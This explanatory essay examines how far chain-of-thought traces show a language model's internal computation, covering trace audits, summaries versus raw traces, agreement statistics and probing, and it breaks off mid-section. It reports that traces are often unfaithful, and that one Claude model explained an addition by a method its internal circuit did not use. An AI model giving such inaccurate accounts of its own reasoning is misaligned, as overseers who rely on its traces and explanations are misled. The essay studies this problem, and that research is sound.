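# What observable reasoning traces can and cannot establish about a language model's internal computation

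## What is a reasoning trace, and what computation lies behind it?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model generates before its final answer. If a user asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the model may first write out a series of divisions and correct a mistake before answering. The practice dates from 2022, when researchers noticed that models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models, known as reasoning models, to write such text without any special prompt, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

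Traces are in ordinary language, so people with no access to a model's internals can read them in bulk, sort them by the method they display, and draw conclusions about how the model works. This is a trace audit. But the auditor sees only the product of the internal computation, which is a long series of numerical operations inside the network, none of which appear in the text.

### How a model produces one token

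Language models process text in tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, numbers or punctuation marks. Nearly all current models are transformers, a network design from 2017, and they produce one token at a time.

1. The network replaces each token of the text so far with a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand entries.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. In each layer an attention unit computes, for every position in the text, how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, and mixes in information from them in those proportions. A feed-forward unit then transforms the vector at each position on its own.
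3. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 entries or more.
4. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text.

The first three steps make up one forward pass. The whole procedure then repeats on a text that is one token longer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes the loop as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ iterations, $\mathcal{M}$ is the network together with its sampling routine, and $\oplus$ means "append".

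The same loop produces the trace and the answer. A developer's blog post, *What Is Reasoning*, illustrates this with gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) OpenAI has published. The model emits a marker token that opens an "analysis" channel, writes its working there, and then emits another marker that opens a "final" channel for the answer. Ordinary software uses the markers to separate the two channels.

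### A sum in two steps

Suppose a prompt asks a model to add 7, 8 and 6 by writing running totals, and the model has already written "7". Assume that each number is one token, and ignore the spaces.

The first forward pass takes in the prompt and the "7". It might give "15" a probability of 97 percent, with the rest spread over "14", "16" and thousands of other tokens. The sampling routine draws "15". The second pass takes in the prompt, the "7" and the "15", and puts nearly all the probability on "21". The trace now reads 7, 15, 21.

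A reader sees only those three numbers, not the runner-up tokens, the vectors in each layer, or how the network got to 21. The network may have added 6 to the written 15. It may have summed all three numbers in the prompt again, without using the 15. Or it may have recalled 21 as the usual continuation of a familiar pattern. Each of these is a sketch of a mechanism, meaning a specific account of which internal components compute what and how they combine to produce the output. The trace is consistent with all three, which philosophers of science call underdetermination.

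Levy and colleagues make the same point with the Catalan numbers, which turn up in counting problems and begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes the sequence needs all the earlier numbers to get the next one. The last step is 42 = 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1, but the list doesn't show this calculation. Someone who saw only the list could guess the formula but couldn't be sure of it.

They then vary the program. One version computes two numbers per call and writes down only the second. Another adds 10 to each number it writes and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back, so its record is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, but it works just as well. These thought experiments about simple functions show that a text can be useful to the process that writes it while being incomplete or misleading for everyone else. Experiments are needed to determine whether any actual model's traces are like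 that.

### The text is one channel between steps

To explain why a model writes at all, Levy and colleagues imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They have to write down anything they want to keep, though they may do a good deal of mental arithmetic before adding each word. Levy and colleagues conclude that only the tokens carry state from one step to the next.

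However, the software that runs a transformer also stores the vectors that the attention units will use again, for each earlier position and at every layer (engineers call the store a key-value cache). When the network processes a new token, attention reads those vectors directly. In the sum above, the second pass can therefore use both the symbol "15" and the vectors that the network computed while processing the prompt and the "7". Those vectors might already encode that only the 6 remains, or even that the total will be 21.

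Levy and colleagues know about the cache, and answer that it holds nothing the network could not recompute from the tokens. This is correct, since deleting the cache and feeding in the same tokens produces the same vectors. But it shows only that the cache adds no information, and an auditor cares about the computation. A human reader cannot recover the vectors from the words without the network's weights. When judging what a trace reveals, it is safer to count two channels between steps, the sampled text and the cached vectors, and a person can read only the text.

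The two channels also differ in which layers they can affect. A vector that layer 20 produced at an earlier position can affect later positions only from layer 21 upward, while a sampled token enters at the first layer and passes through all of them. Writing a result down therefore lets the model use every layer to process it. Without writing, the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent steps the model can complete.

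### Four texts that people confuse

The raw trace consists of the tokens that the model generated before its answer. A summarised trace is a paraphrase of the raw trace that a provider shows to users. A worked solution is the set of steps shown inside the final answer, such as lines of algebra. An explanation on request is the model's reply when a user asks afterwards how it reached its result, and the model generates this reply in new forward passes.

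All four can look alike on the page. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, gives an example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The response contains a block labelled as thinking, with three divisions and the result 21, followed by an answer that names the Euclidean algorithm and works through it. The first block is a summary and the second is a worked solution, so the example contains no raw trace. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models uses the capital of France as its sample question. The summary in that example reads like a record of deliberation, since it is written in the first person and describes considering a hint of the city's charm before settling on a direct answer.

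Experts also sometimes call a summary a chain of thought. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI then told Quanta Magazine that the company had "released the chain of thought", but it had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts had produced with the help of another model.

When a user asks a model "how did you get that?", the model may also have to answer without its earlier trace in context. With older Claude models, Anthropic's software removes earlier thinking from the context once the user sends a new message, and OpenAI describes a similar default for its models before GPT-5.6. Newer models keep the trace in context by default, but this does not guarantee that their explanations match the computation. A Claude model once explained an addition by the schoolbook method of carrying, while the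 circuit that researchers traced inside it worked differently.

### What outsiders can obtain

Anyone can get worked solutions from any provider, and usually explanations on request, but the three largest American providers withhold the raw trace for the models they host.

Anthropic states that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought". It is a summary written by a different model, and no display setting returns the original. Newer Claude models hide even the summary unless the developer asks for it. Each response includes the full reasoning in encrypted form so that the developer can send it back in the next request. On several recent models, a request that tries to draw the internal reasoning into the answer may be refused. OpenAI and Google, for its Gemini models, also return summaries only to developers who opt in and keep the underlying reasoning hidden. Google's *Gemini thinking*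 warns that a summary may be empty even when the encrypted reasoning is present.

Outsiders also cannot see the token probabilities, at least for OpenAI's current family of models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the settings that return these probabilities whenever reasoning is on. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a given word in the output was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

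Providers do disclose the amount of reasoning, because they bill for it. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, reports how many reasoning tokens each prompt setting used but scores only the final legal assessment. It excludes the reasoning summary, which was often empty and was at best a "compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" of reasoning that nobody outside the provider could check. This approach seems right, because a token count measures how much the model wrote and doesn't show what method it used.

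Other developers are more open. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents a reasoning_content field that returns the chain of thought alongside the answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for finding errors in traces, lists Qwen and Mistral models as returning raw reasoning. Anyone who runs gpt-oss also gets the raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the trace is meant for analysis and safety research, and advises developers to show end users a summary instead because the raw text may contain harmful material or confidential instructions.

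When a model's weights are published, researchers can run the network themselves and record every vector in it. Studies that compare traces with internal measurements therefore depend heavily on open-weight models, unless a closed provider does the work or grants special access. Applying their results to the strongest closed models requires an extra assumption. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, particularly those on smaller open models, may not always generalise to the latest products.

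The age of a collection of traces also matters, because successive generations of Claude models can return different kinds of text. According to *extended thinking*, an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. *When the Chain Breaks* lists the reasoning that developers receive from Claude Opus 4 as raw, which conflicts with Anthropic's account. If an audit does not record the model version, the date and the display setting, readers cannot tell which kind of text it examined.

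### What the training rewards

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. In the simplest form, developers take a problem with a known answer and have the model generate many attempts, each with a trace and a final answer. A program scores each attempt by comparing its final answer with the correct one. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights so that the tokens in successful attempts become more probable. After many rounds on many problems, the model tends to write traces that lead to correct answers.

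That score does not depend on whether the trace describes the computation. In the earlier sum, a network that writes 15 and then adds 6 to it produces the same text and answer as one that writes 15 and then sums the three numbers from the prompt. Both earn the same reward, so training does not favour the first. Levy and colleagues argue more generally that methods that optimise only the final answer place no specific constraint on the reasoning tokens, as long as they help to produce that answer. Pavel Izmailov, a New York University researcher who also works for Anthropic and was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that the chances are "not very high" that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces.

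A reward for correct answers does not push the text away from the computation either, so it leaves open whether the two match. When a problem is too long for one forward pass, the network has to put intermediate results somewhere, and a model that learned language from human writing may well write them out as a person would.

### Faithfulness, and how to look inside

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what actually produced the answer. Levy and colleagues take the idea from Jacovi and Goldberg and contrast it with plausibility, which only requires that the explanation convince a reader. A proof can be valid, and so highly plausible, even if the network reached its conclusion another way. Levy and colleagues state flatly that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation, but the studies they cite support a weaker claim, which they also make, that traces are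 not reliably faithful. Some traces may still be faithful. Researchers also measure faithfulness in several ways, so percentages from different studies are seldom directly comparable.

To test a claim about mechanism, researchers need to look at activations, the numbers the network computes during a forward pass. They can train a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression, to read some quantity from those activations. For example, they might train one to predict the running total from the vectors at the position of the "15". If the probe succeeds on new sums, the information is present there, but the network may not use it.

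Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in particular activations. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, say one that adds 7, 8 and 6 and one that adds 7, 9 and 6, and copies selected activations from the second run into the first. If the output changes from 21 to 22, the answer depends on information in those activations.

### Three questions

It helps to keep three questions apart, because each calls for its own kind of evidence.

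- What does the text say? Reading answers this. An auditor can establish that a trace lists running totals, that the totals are correct, and that the answer follows from them.
- What does the text do? Here someone has to change the text and watch the result. If a researcher replaces the written "15" with "16" and the model continues with "22", the written number fed into the answer. If the model still writes "21", it got there without that number, or noticed the error and corrected for it.
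- How does the network compute? This takes measurements inside the model, or a mathematical argument about what a network of a given size can and cannot do.

Much of the disagreement about AI reasoning arises because people answer the third question with evidence for the first. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would", and pointed to the published text. In the same article, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, proposes that such models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the words of the trace mainly serve to make a correct continuation more likely. Both accounts predict pages of orderly, correct steps before a correct answer, so we can't tell which account is right by reading those pages.

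## How is an independent audit of traces carried out, and how far can its labels be trusted?

Reading a trace can establish its content only if another careful reader would describe the text the same way. To try to secure this agreement, an auditor sorts many traces by written rules, then reports how often each kind occurs. The auditor did not train the model and usually cannot inspect its internals.

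One audit was part of a study of counting, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026). Dai and Fan gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many items there were. They lengthened the string until the model no longer gave the exact number more than half the time, and called that length the model's counting capacity. The median capacity was 50 items. They also compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the median model generated 224 times as many tokens, but the median capacity did not change. They read the traces to find out why the extra text did not help.

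### Choosing and labelling the traces

An audit starts by establishing where the traces came from. Dai and Fan retrieved theirs from the serving company's archive of past responses rather than running new prompts, so each trace belonged to the original test. The archive held reasoning text for 117 of the 122 measurements made with reasoning on. For some providers, that text was a summary of a hidden trace. An auditor should mark every record as raw or summarised before anyone labels it, because the two kinds of text can receive different labels even when the underlying reasoning is the same.

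Dai and Fan took up to sixteen responses per model, spaced evenly over string length, which gave 1,728 traces. They classified all 697 that ended in a wrong answer and all 305 that ended in a right answer near or above the model's capacity. They read only a sample of the other 726, which were right answers to shorter strings. Failures are therefore overrepresented in the traces behind their percentages, which do not estimate how often such traces occur in ordinary use. Traces from one model also tend to resemble each other, so the 697 carry less information than 697 unrelated traces would.

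The codebook defines each label and settles borderline cases before coding starts. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) includes one with two main labels, derivation and enumeration. Pang and Wang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to read the code of a short function that turns one string of digits into another and find inputs that would produce a given output. One of the functions adds the first and last digits and uses the remainder after division by 5 as the new first digit. It also replaces each middle digit with its remainder after division by 5, and drops the last digit.

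Suppose the output is 424331344. A model that derives an answer might set the last input digit to 0, work out that the first must then be 4, copy the middle digits, and arrive at 4243313440. A model that enumerates writes out complete ten-digit strings and tests each one. Many traces mix the two, so the coder has to decide whether most of the digits came from equations or guesses. A trace that sets up equations but doesn't use them counts as enumeration. A label such as fixed-stride recognition needs a similar rule, since a trace can mention a constant spacing between items without using it to reach the answer.

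Coders should not know whether the final answer was right. A coder who knows the answer is wrong will tend to find an error in the trace, and may miss the same error in a trace that reached the right answer. Pang and Wang used a language model, Gemini-3.0-Flash, as their coder and gave it the problem and the response but no score.

The labeling rules still let the outcome affect the labels. The judge had a third label for traces stuck in repetition, and one sign was a very long response with no final answer. Pang and Wang merged this label into enumeration for their main results. A trace that began by deriving digits and then got stuck could therefore count as enumeration partly because it gave no final answer. They conclude that their model abandons derivation on unfamiliar problems and loses accuracy as a result, but some of the link between enumeration and lower accuracy comes from how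 the label was defined.

### Measuring agreement

Two coders who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of traces on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses the label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

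Suppose two coders read the same 200 traces and decide whether each one is an enumeration. Coder A applies the label to 120, coder B applies it to 110, and they agree on 170. It follows that both applied the label to 100 traces, only A to 20, only B to 10, and neither to 70.

| | B applies the label | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A applies the label | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| A does not | 10 | 70 | 80 |
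| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Observed agreement is 170/200, or 0.85. By chance, both would apply the label with probability 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33, and both would withhold it with probability 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so expected agreement is 0.51. Kappa is then 0.34/0.49, or about 0.69.

The adjustment matters most for rare labels. Suppose each coder applies a label to 10 of the 200 traces, and only five of those traces are the same. The coders agree on 190 traces, so raw agreement is 95 percent. But the agreement expected by chance is 90.5 percent, so kappa is only 0.47.

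Pang and Wang checked their judge by labelling 100 randomly chosen traces themselves, and they agreed with it on 96. They report this as raw agreement. Kappa would be 0.92 if the two labels were equally common in the sample, and about 0.78 if one label applied to 90 percent of the traces. Either value would be good for a judgement of this kind.

High agreement between annotators can still leave part of the procedure untested. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) used a language model to divide traces into steps and assign each step to one of six kinds of thinking, such as remembering, applying and evaluating. Two people then labelled 1,633 of the steps. Their kappa was 0.89 with each other, and 0.92 and 0.91 with the model. One of the two was an author and the other had been trained by the authors, so outsiders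 working from the written definitions might agree less. The kappas also cover only the labels, and one author checked where the model had divided the traces by inspecting 50 samples.

How a trace is divided into steps can change the result. *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) labelled the same traces twice, once by sentence and once by paragraph. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20b at medium effort averaged a similar number of labelled steps per trace by sentence (226 and 216), but by paragraph Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged more than twice as many (80 and 31).

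### Correcting a reported share

Every coder mislabels some traces, and the mistakes can distort the headline figure. To correct for them an auditor needs two rates, which come from a sample with trustworthy labels. Sensitivity is the proportion of traces deserving the label that receive it. Specificity is the proportion of the other traces that the coder correctly leaves without it. If the true share is $\pi$, the coder will flag a share

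$$q = \mathrm{Se}\,\pi + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\pi)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

Suppose a classifier flags 30 percent of traces as enumeration, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected share is (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or 20 percent. In a set of 1,000 traces, 200 are enumeration and the classifier flags 180 of them, but it also flags 120 of the other 800. The reported share is therefore 1.5 times the true share, and 40 percent of the flagged traces are mislabeled.

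Comparisons between models are more reliable, as long as the coder's error rates are the same for both. The observed gap then equals the true gap multiplied by $\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1$, so errors make a difference look smaller than it is. On the hardest of Pang and Wang's tests, where the function changes the length of the string, the judge labelled 48 percent of one model's traces as derivation and 91 percent of a second model's. The second model's training had also included functions with exactly one input for each output. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.96, the true shares would be about 48 and 95 percent.

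Errors that differ between the models are more dangerous. If Pang and Wang's 100 checked traces were spread evenly over two models and five test sets, only ten came from each combination, which is too few to show whether the judge did worse on one model's style. But a gap of 43 points is large, and the judge would have to be wrong far more often than 4 percent of the time to create it from nothing. The difference in displayed strategy is very probably real. (Pang and Wang also looked for the strategy in the model's hidden states, which is evidence of another kind.)

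A better strategy in the trace did not always lead to more accurate answers. When Pang and Wang raised the proportion of one-input functions in training from half to three quarters, the share of traces that used derivation rose again, but accuracy fell. They read the errors and found traces with the right method but mistakes in the arithmetic.

### Checking whether the answer follows

A strategy label describes the method shown in a trace, while a derivability check tests whether the written steps lead to the final answer. The coder covers the answer, follows only the written steps, writes down the result and compares it with the covered answer. The earlier trace that lists 7, 15 and 21 passes. A trace fails if the only text before its answer of 21 is a claim that the addition was careful, even though 21 is correct.

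The codebook needs a rule for premises that appear in a trace without any derivation, because two coders who treat them differently will report different rates. For example, a trace may include the statement that a string has 57 commas and the conclusion that it has 58 items. The 58 follows from the 57, but nothing in the text shows how the model got the 57.

Dai and Fan found that in 434 of the 697 incorrect traces, or 62 percent, a reader could not derive the returned number from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces mentioned counting but contained no count, some contradicted the answer that followed, and others confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began. The 434 also include traces that broke off before the end. A trace cut off when the model runs out of tokens fails the check because it is incomplete, and that failure is little evidence about whether the steps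 it does contain were the ones that mattered. It would help to know the rate without the incomplete traces.

Correct answers can also fail the check. Of the 80 audited correct answers for strings longer than the model's capacity, 30 had no completed count in the trace. One model with a capacity of 132 correctly answered 198, but the tally in its trace stops at 93. The trace then states that there is no precise way to verify the total and gives 198 as the answer.

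Dai and Fan infer that the count was available to the model without counting. The trace alone cannot support this claim about the model's internal computation. The model may have made a lucky estimate, since right answers above capacity are by definition exceptions. If the text is a summary, it may have left out a tally that was in the raw trace. Dai and Fan's measurements inside six open-weight models provide more direct evidence.

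### How the wrong counts went wrong

Dai and Fan also sorted the 697 incorrect traces by the way they failed. Each trace appears once.

| Group | What the traces show | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer decoupled from the trace | A number appears before any counting, and every later check agrees with it (57); the trace describes a method without carrying it out (47) | 104 |
| Counting its own output | The model counts an inaccurate copy of the string (26); its list runs past the true end (96); its list stops at a round number (125) | 247 |
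| Slips in a genuine count | The last, incomplete block has the wrong size (95); a correct formula uses a quantity that the model never measured (56) | 151 |
| Failure to commit or deliver | The model recounts until its token budget runs out (140); the answer never reaches the visible output (55) | 195 |

In the largest group, the model writes the sequence out again, or writes a numbered list, and reports where its own copy stops instead of counting the string in the prompt. In one trace, the model reached 1,000 before noting that it still had to count the string. An auditor who checked only whether a trace contained an enumeration would give these traces the same label as a careful count.

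The last group helps explain the number of tokens used in reasoning. Some of its traces reach the correct number, then abandon it and start again. Above capacity, the median trace used about 2,100 reasoning tokens when the answer was correct, about 2,700 when the model returned a wrong number, and about 6,400 when it returned no number. Nearly all of the traces with no number ended at the token limit.

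The table and the derivability figure measure different things. Only 104 traces fall into the group whose answer is decoupled from the trace, so at least 330 of the 434 underivable answers come from the other three groups. Even if every trace in the last group failed the check, at least 135 of the failures would be traces in which the model did some counting, so an underivable answer does not mean that the trace contains no work.

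We also can't tell whether underivable answers are a sign of error without running the same check on the correct answers to shorter strings, which Dai and Fan only sampled. They describe those traces as short counts or bare assertions, and say that several models use the same template for strings within and beyond their capacity. A confident, orderly trace from such a model is therefore weak evidence that the count is right.

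A language model helped with the classification, under a fixed rubric. Dai and Fan recomputed the statistics from the recorded labels and checked every quoted excerpt against the stored trace. These checks guard against faulty sums and invented quotations, but they do not show how often the labels are wrong, and Dai and Fan report no agreement figure. If the labelling had the sensitivity and specificity of the earlier example, the corrected share of underivable answers would be 63 percent, almost the same as the reported share. If it had wrongly marked 30 percent of the derivable answers as underivable and missed 5 percent of the underivable ones, the share would drop to about half. Errors would need to be roughly that common to overturn the finding that most of the wrong answers do not follow from the text.

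Dai and Fan call exposed reasoning "behavioral evidence rather than a faithful record of internal computation", and note that some providers supply a paraphrase, so the classification "describes what the trace displays". This is the right limit, but they overstep it when they call lists that stop at a round number the "trace-level mechanism" behind the models' preference for round answers. The traces show that such lists accompany round answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether the list produces the answer or something earlier in the computation produces both.

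### Other ways to sort traces

Dai and Fan, like Pang and Wang, chose categories to fit one task. Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, tried to derive them from the text instead. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 models and looked for three-word sentence openings that recur across many traces and several subjects, such as "let me check". A second program turned each of the 5,464 openings into a vector that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped the vectors. This produced seven types of passage, which Lee and colleagues call operators. They include inferring, hypothesising and backtracking, which covers openings like "wait no".

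The method needs no labels from people, but it still involves judgement. Lee and colleagues tried between six and eleven clusters and kept seven because seven gave the highest agreement with a language model acting as judge (a kappa of 0.693). The seven types are therefore partly the ones this judge could most easily recognise. Three judges then sorted 350 fresh passages into the seven types, using only names, short descriptions and typical openings. They matched the program on 70 to 76 percent of the passages, compared with the 14 percent expected by chance. The types are clearly recognisable, but a second reader would label about a quarter of the passages differently.

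The names can also overstate what a model did. "Backtracking", for example, suggests that the model gave up on an approach. Lee and colleagues had a judge examine 1,294 backtracking passages from a set of science questions, and found that fewer than 2 percent abandoned the strategy, while 85 percent rechecked a single calculation or claim.

Shahariar and colleagues instead fixed six states in advance: starting, deducing, bringing in outside help such as a recalled fact or a test case, expressing uncertainty, backtracking and concluding. GPT-4o-mini assigned the states, and the researchers calculated how often each state followed each of the others. These frequencies summarize a model's style compactly and make it easy to see, for example, that one model returns to deduction after expressing doubt while another stops.

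However, some of the regularity in these portraits comes from the annotation scheme, which allows the starting state only at the beginning of a trace and the concluding state only at the end. Shahariar and colleagues report that all the models move through the same structure, but a coder choosing among six states under these rules could hardly have found anything else. Two people reviewed a tenth of the labels, with a kappa of 0.89. If they could see the machine's labels as they worked, that figure is probably too high, because accepting a label is easier than arriving at it independently. Shahariar and colleagues say that they are modelling the text and make no claim about neural mechanisms.

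All these audits pool traces from many questions, but an auditor can also ask one model the same question a hundred times, cluster the traces by similarity and read a few from each cluster. This shows whether the model has one usual approach to the question or several. Dai and Fan's data cannot show this, because they asked each model about each length only once. The share of traces in each cluster depends on how much randomness the sampling allows and on how many clusters the auditor chooses. Two clusters may differ only in wording, so someone has to read them before labeling them as different strategies.

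Counting keywords requires fewer resources than any other audit method. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models that accept images to follow a spiral line and name the coloured dots along it in order. As the spiral's turns got closer together, the traces seemed to shift from following the line to reconstructing its geometry. To measure this, the researchers counted expressions such as "inner ring", angles in degrees and pairs of coordinates. The counts were higher on the tighter spirals for five of the six models.

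Keyword matching does not take into account how the model uses an expression. Hong and colleagues present one trace as an example of step-by-step tracing, but it gives the coordinates of two dots as it moves from one to the next, and their rule would count those coordinates as a sign of geometric reconstruction. They warn that the counts are "only" an "indirect indicator of trends in visible reasoning style" and do not measure internal reasoning. The trend within one model is still informative, because false matches of this kind should be about as common at every spacing.

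### Comparing a summary with a raw trace

Keyword counts also show what happens when an audit mixes summaries with full reasoning text. Hong and colleagues counted signs of self-correction, such as "wait" and "let me check", in traces from six models. They had only the providers' summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but had the reasoning text itself for the other three. The average counts per trace on the tightest spirals were as follows.

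| Model | Text available | Reasoning tokens | Self-correction markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summary | 537 | 6.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | Summary | 3,443 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Summary | 1,337 | 1.66 |
| GLM-4.6V | Reasoning text | 854 | 19.49 |
| Kimi K3 | Reasoning text | 4,631 | 16.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Reasoning text | 1,311 | 24.23 |

The three models with summarised traces have the lowest counts both here and on the looser spirals. They may reconsider less, but a summariser may well omit a "wait" that led nowhere. The researchers also used different word lists for different models, and for Gemini they searched only the bold headings. They suggest that Gemini's low count of geometric terms probably reflects its limited summary.

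Dividing markers by tokens would make the comparison between models worse. Qwen's traces contain about 18 markers per 1,000 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.4's about 0.4, but GPT-5.4's markers are counted in the summary, while its tokens are counted in the hidden reasoning.

Summarization can also distort derivability checks. A summary may replace a long tally with a sentence saying that the model counted the items, and the trace then fails the check even though the raw version would have passed. Dai and Fan quote a trace in which the model claims to have performed "multiple checks" on its count without showing any work. That would be good evidence of empty narration in a raw trace, but a summary might be fairly describing work that the reader cannot see. Their total of 434 includes both raw traces and summaries, so we cannot use it to determine how much of the gap is between the model's answer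 and its reasoning, and how much is between its reasoning and the summary.

Auditors sometimes disagree about whether a trace is raw reasoning or a summary. Lee and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among models that expose raw reasoning, while Hong and colleagues treat its output as a summary, which fits Anthropic's description of its Claude 4 models. The disagreement affects one of the main results of *ReasonOps*. A classifier that used the operators and common phrases from the traces identified which of the 12 models had written a trace 80 percent of the time, and Lee and colleagues interpret this as a reasoning fingerprint for each family. If the Claude traces were summaries, part of Claude's fingerprint comes from the model that summarised them.

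A trace can differ greatly from a more polished text. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues applied their labels to the reasoning traces of seven open models and to the worked solutions in the final answers. Steps that evaluate earlier work made up 18.8 percent of the traces and 5.4 percent of the solutions. Like these solutions, a provider's summary leaves out much of the deliberation. An auditor who compared one model's traces with another's solutions would wrongly conclude that the second model rarely checks its work.

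The simplest remedy is to compare raw traces only with raw traces, and summaries only with summaries. If that is impossible, an auditor can estimate the distortion by taking raw traces from an open model, having another model summarise them, and labelling both versions without knowing which summary belongs to which trace. The auditor then treats the raw-trace labels as correct and calculates the sensitivity and specificity of the summary labels for use in the correction above. This estimate is rough because a provider's own summariser may keep and drop different things.

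## What follows when a trace shows a strategy such as fixed-stride recognition?

Suppose an audit uses raw traces, the coders agree, and the answers follow from the written steps. The auditor can then report which strategy each trace displays, but not yet whether the network used that strategy. A small example shows what it would take to find out.

Fixed-stride recognition is a label for traces that describe items as recurring at a constant spacing and derive the answer from that spacing. No published audit appears to use this label. The closest cases come from two sources. Dai and Fan describe traces in which models counted in equal groups, and the benchmark *OrdinalBench* (2026) has a "stride" setting that requires the model to count every k steps along a path in an image. The example below is therefore constructed, and its outcomes are predictions.

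### A row of marks

A prompt shows a row of 360 symbols, all dots except for an X at positions 3, 10, 17 and so on to the end. The model must find the position of the 50th X. Its trace reads, "The marks come every 7 places, so the answer is 3 + 49 × 7 = 346." The answer is correct and follows from the written steps.

At least three internal routes could produce this text.

- The network could multiply. It compares the first few marks, represents their spacing as the number 7, and combines that with the 3 and the 49.
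- The network could look back. Attention links each mark to the one seven places before it, and the network uses these links to find the 50th. Nothing inside it has to stand for the number 7 until it writes the sentence about spacing.
- The network could settle the answer first. It arrives at 346 before it writes any rule, perhaps because its training data contained many similar puzzles, and then writes a rule that fits.

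A real network might also mix these routes, for example by estimating the answer early and then adjusting it to match the written sum.

### How much the text counts as evidence

To compare two mechanisms, A and B, we ask how probable the observed text would be under each. The quotient is called the likelihood ratio, and it converts the odds before reading into the odds after reading:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{text})}{P(B \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid A)}{P(\text{text} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

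Suppose an auditor initially considers it equally likely that a network multiplied or that it settled the answer first. If either kind of network would produce this trace 80 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. A thousand more traces like it would not help, because each would leave the odds unchanged. If a network that settled the answer first would produce the trace only 20 percent of the time, the ratio would be 4, and the auditor could be 80 percent confident that the network multiplied.

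Nobody knows these probabilities, but we have reason to expect ratios near 1 for tidy traces, since models learn to write from human solutions, which usually state the rule before the result. An untidy trace can be more informative. If 346 appears in the first line and the search for a spacing comes only afterward, that order is more probable under the answer-first route.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the ratio is exactly 1. It compares two small networks of noisy on-off units, one in which the units feed back into each other and one in which the signal passes along a chain. For any input, both networks have the same output probabilities after the usual delay, so no number of trials that record only input and output can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, multiplying the odds by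 about 1.19 per trial. Recording all four units gives the same odds in about four trials.

Training can also produce such differences without anyone designing them. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a string of bits contained an even or odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. They then used activation patching to find the smallest group of units that carried the even-or-odd information. This group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

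Networks with the same behaviour can still have internal structure in common. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers on the same simple random process from different starting weights. Their final weights were almost unrelated, but each network had a three-dimensional part of its activations that was necessary and sufficient for the task, and the changes within that part matched the process that had generated the data. Whether two networks share a mechanism therefore depends on how finely we describe it. For example, two networks that multiply 49 by 7 with different neurons share a mechanism if we describe it as multiplication, but not if we describe it neuron by neuron. The routes in the example differ even at the coarser level, and some of them give different answers when the prompt or the trace changes.

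### Shifting the marks

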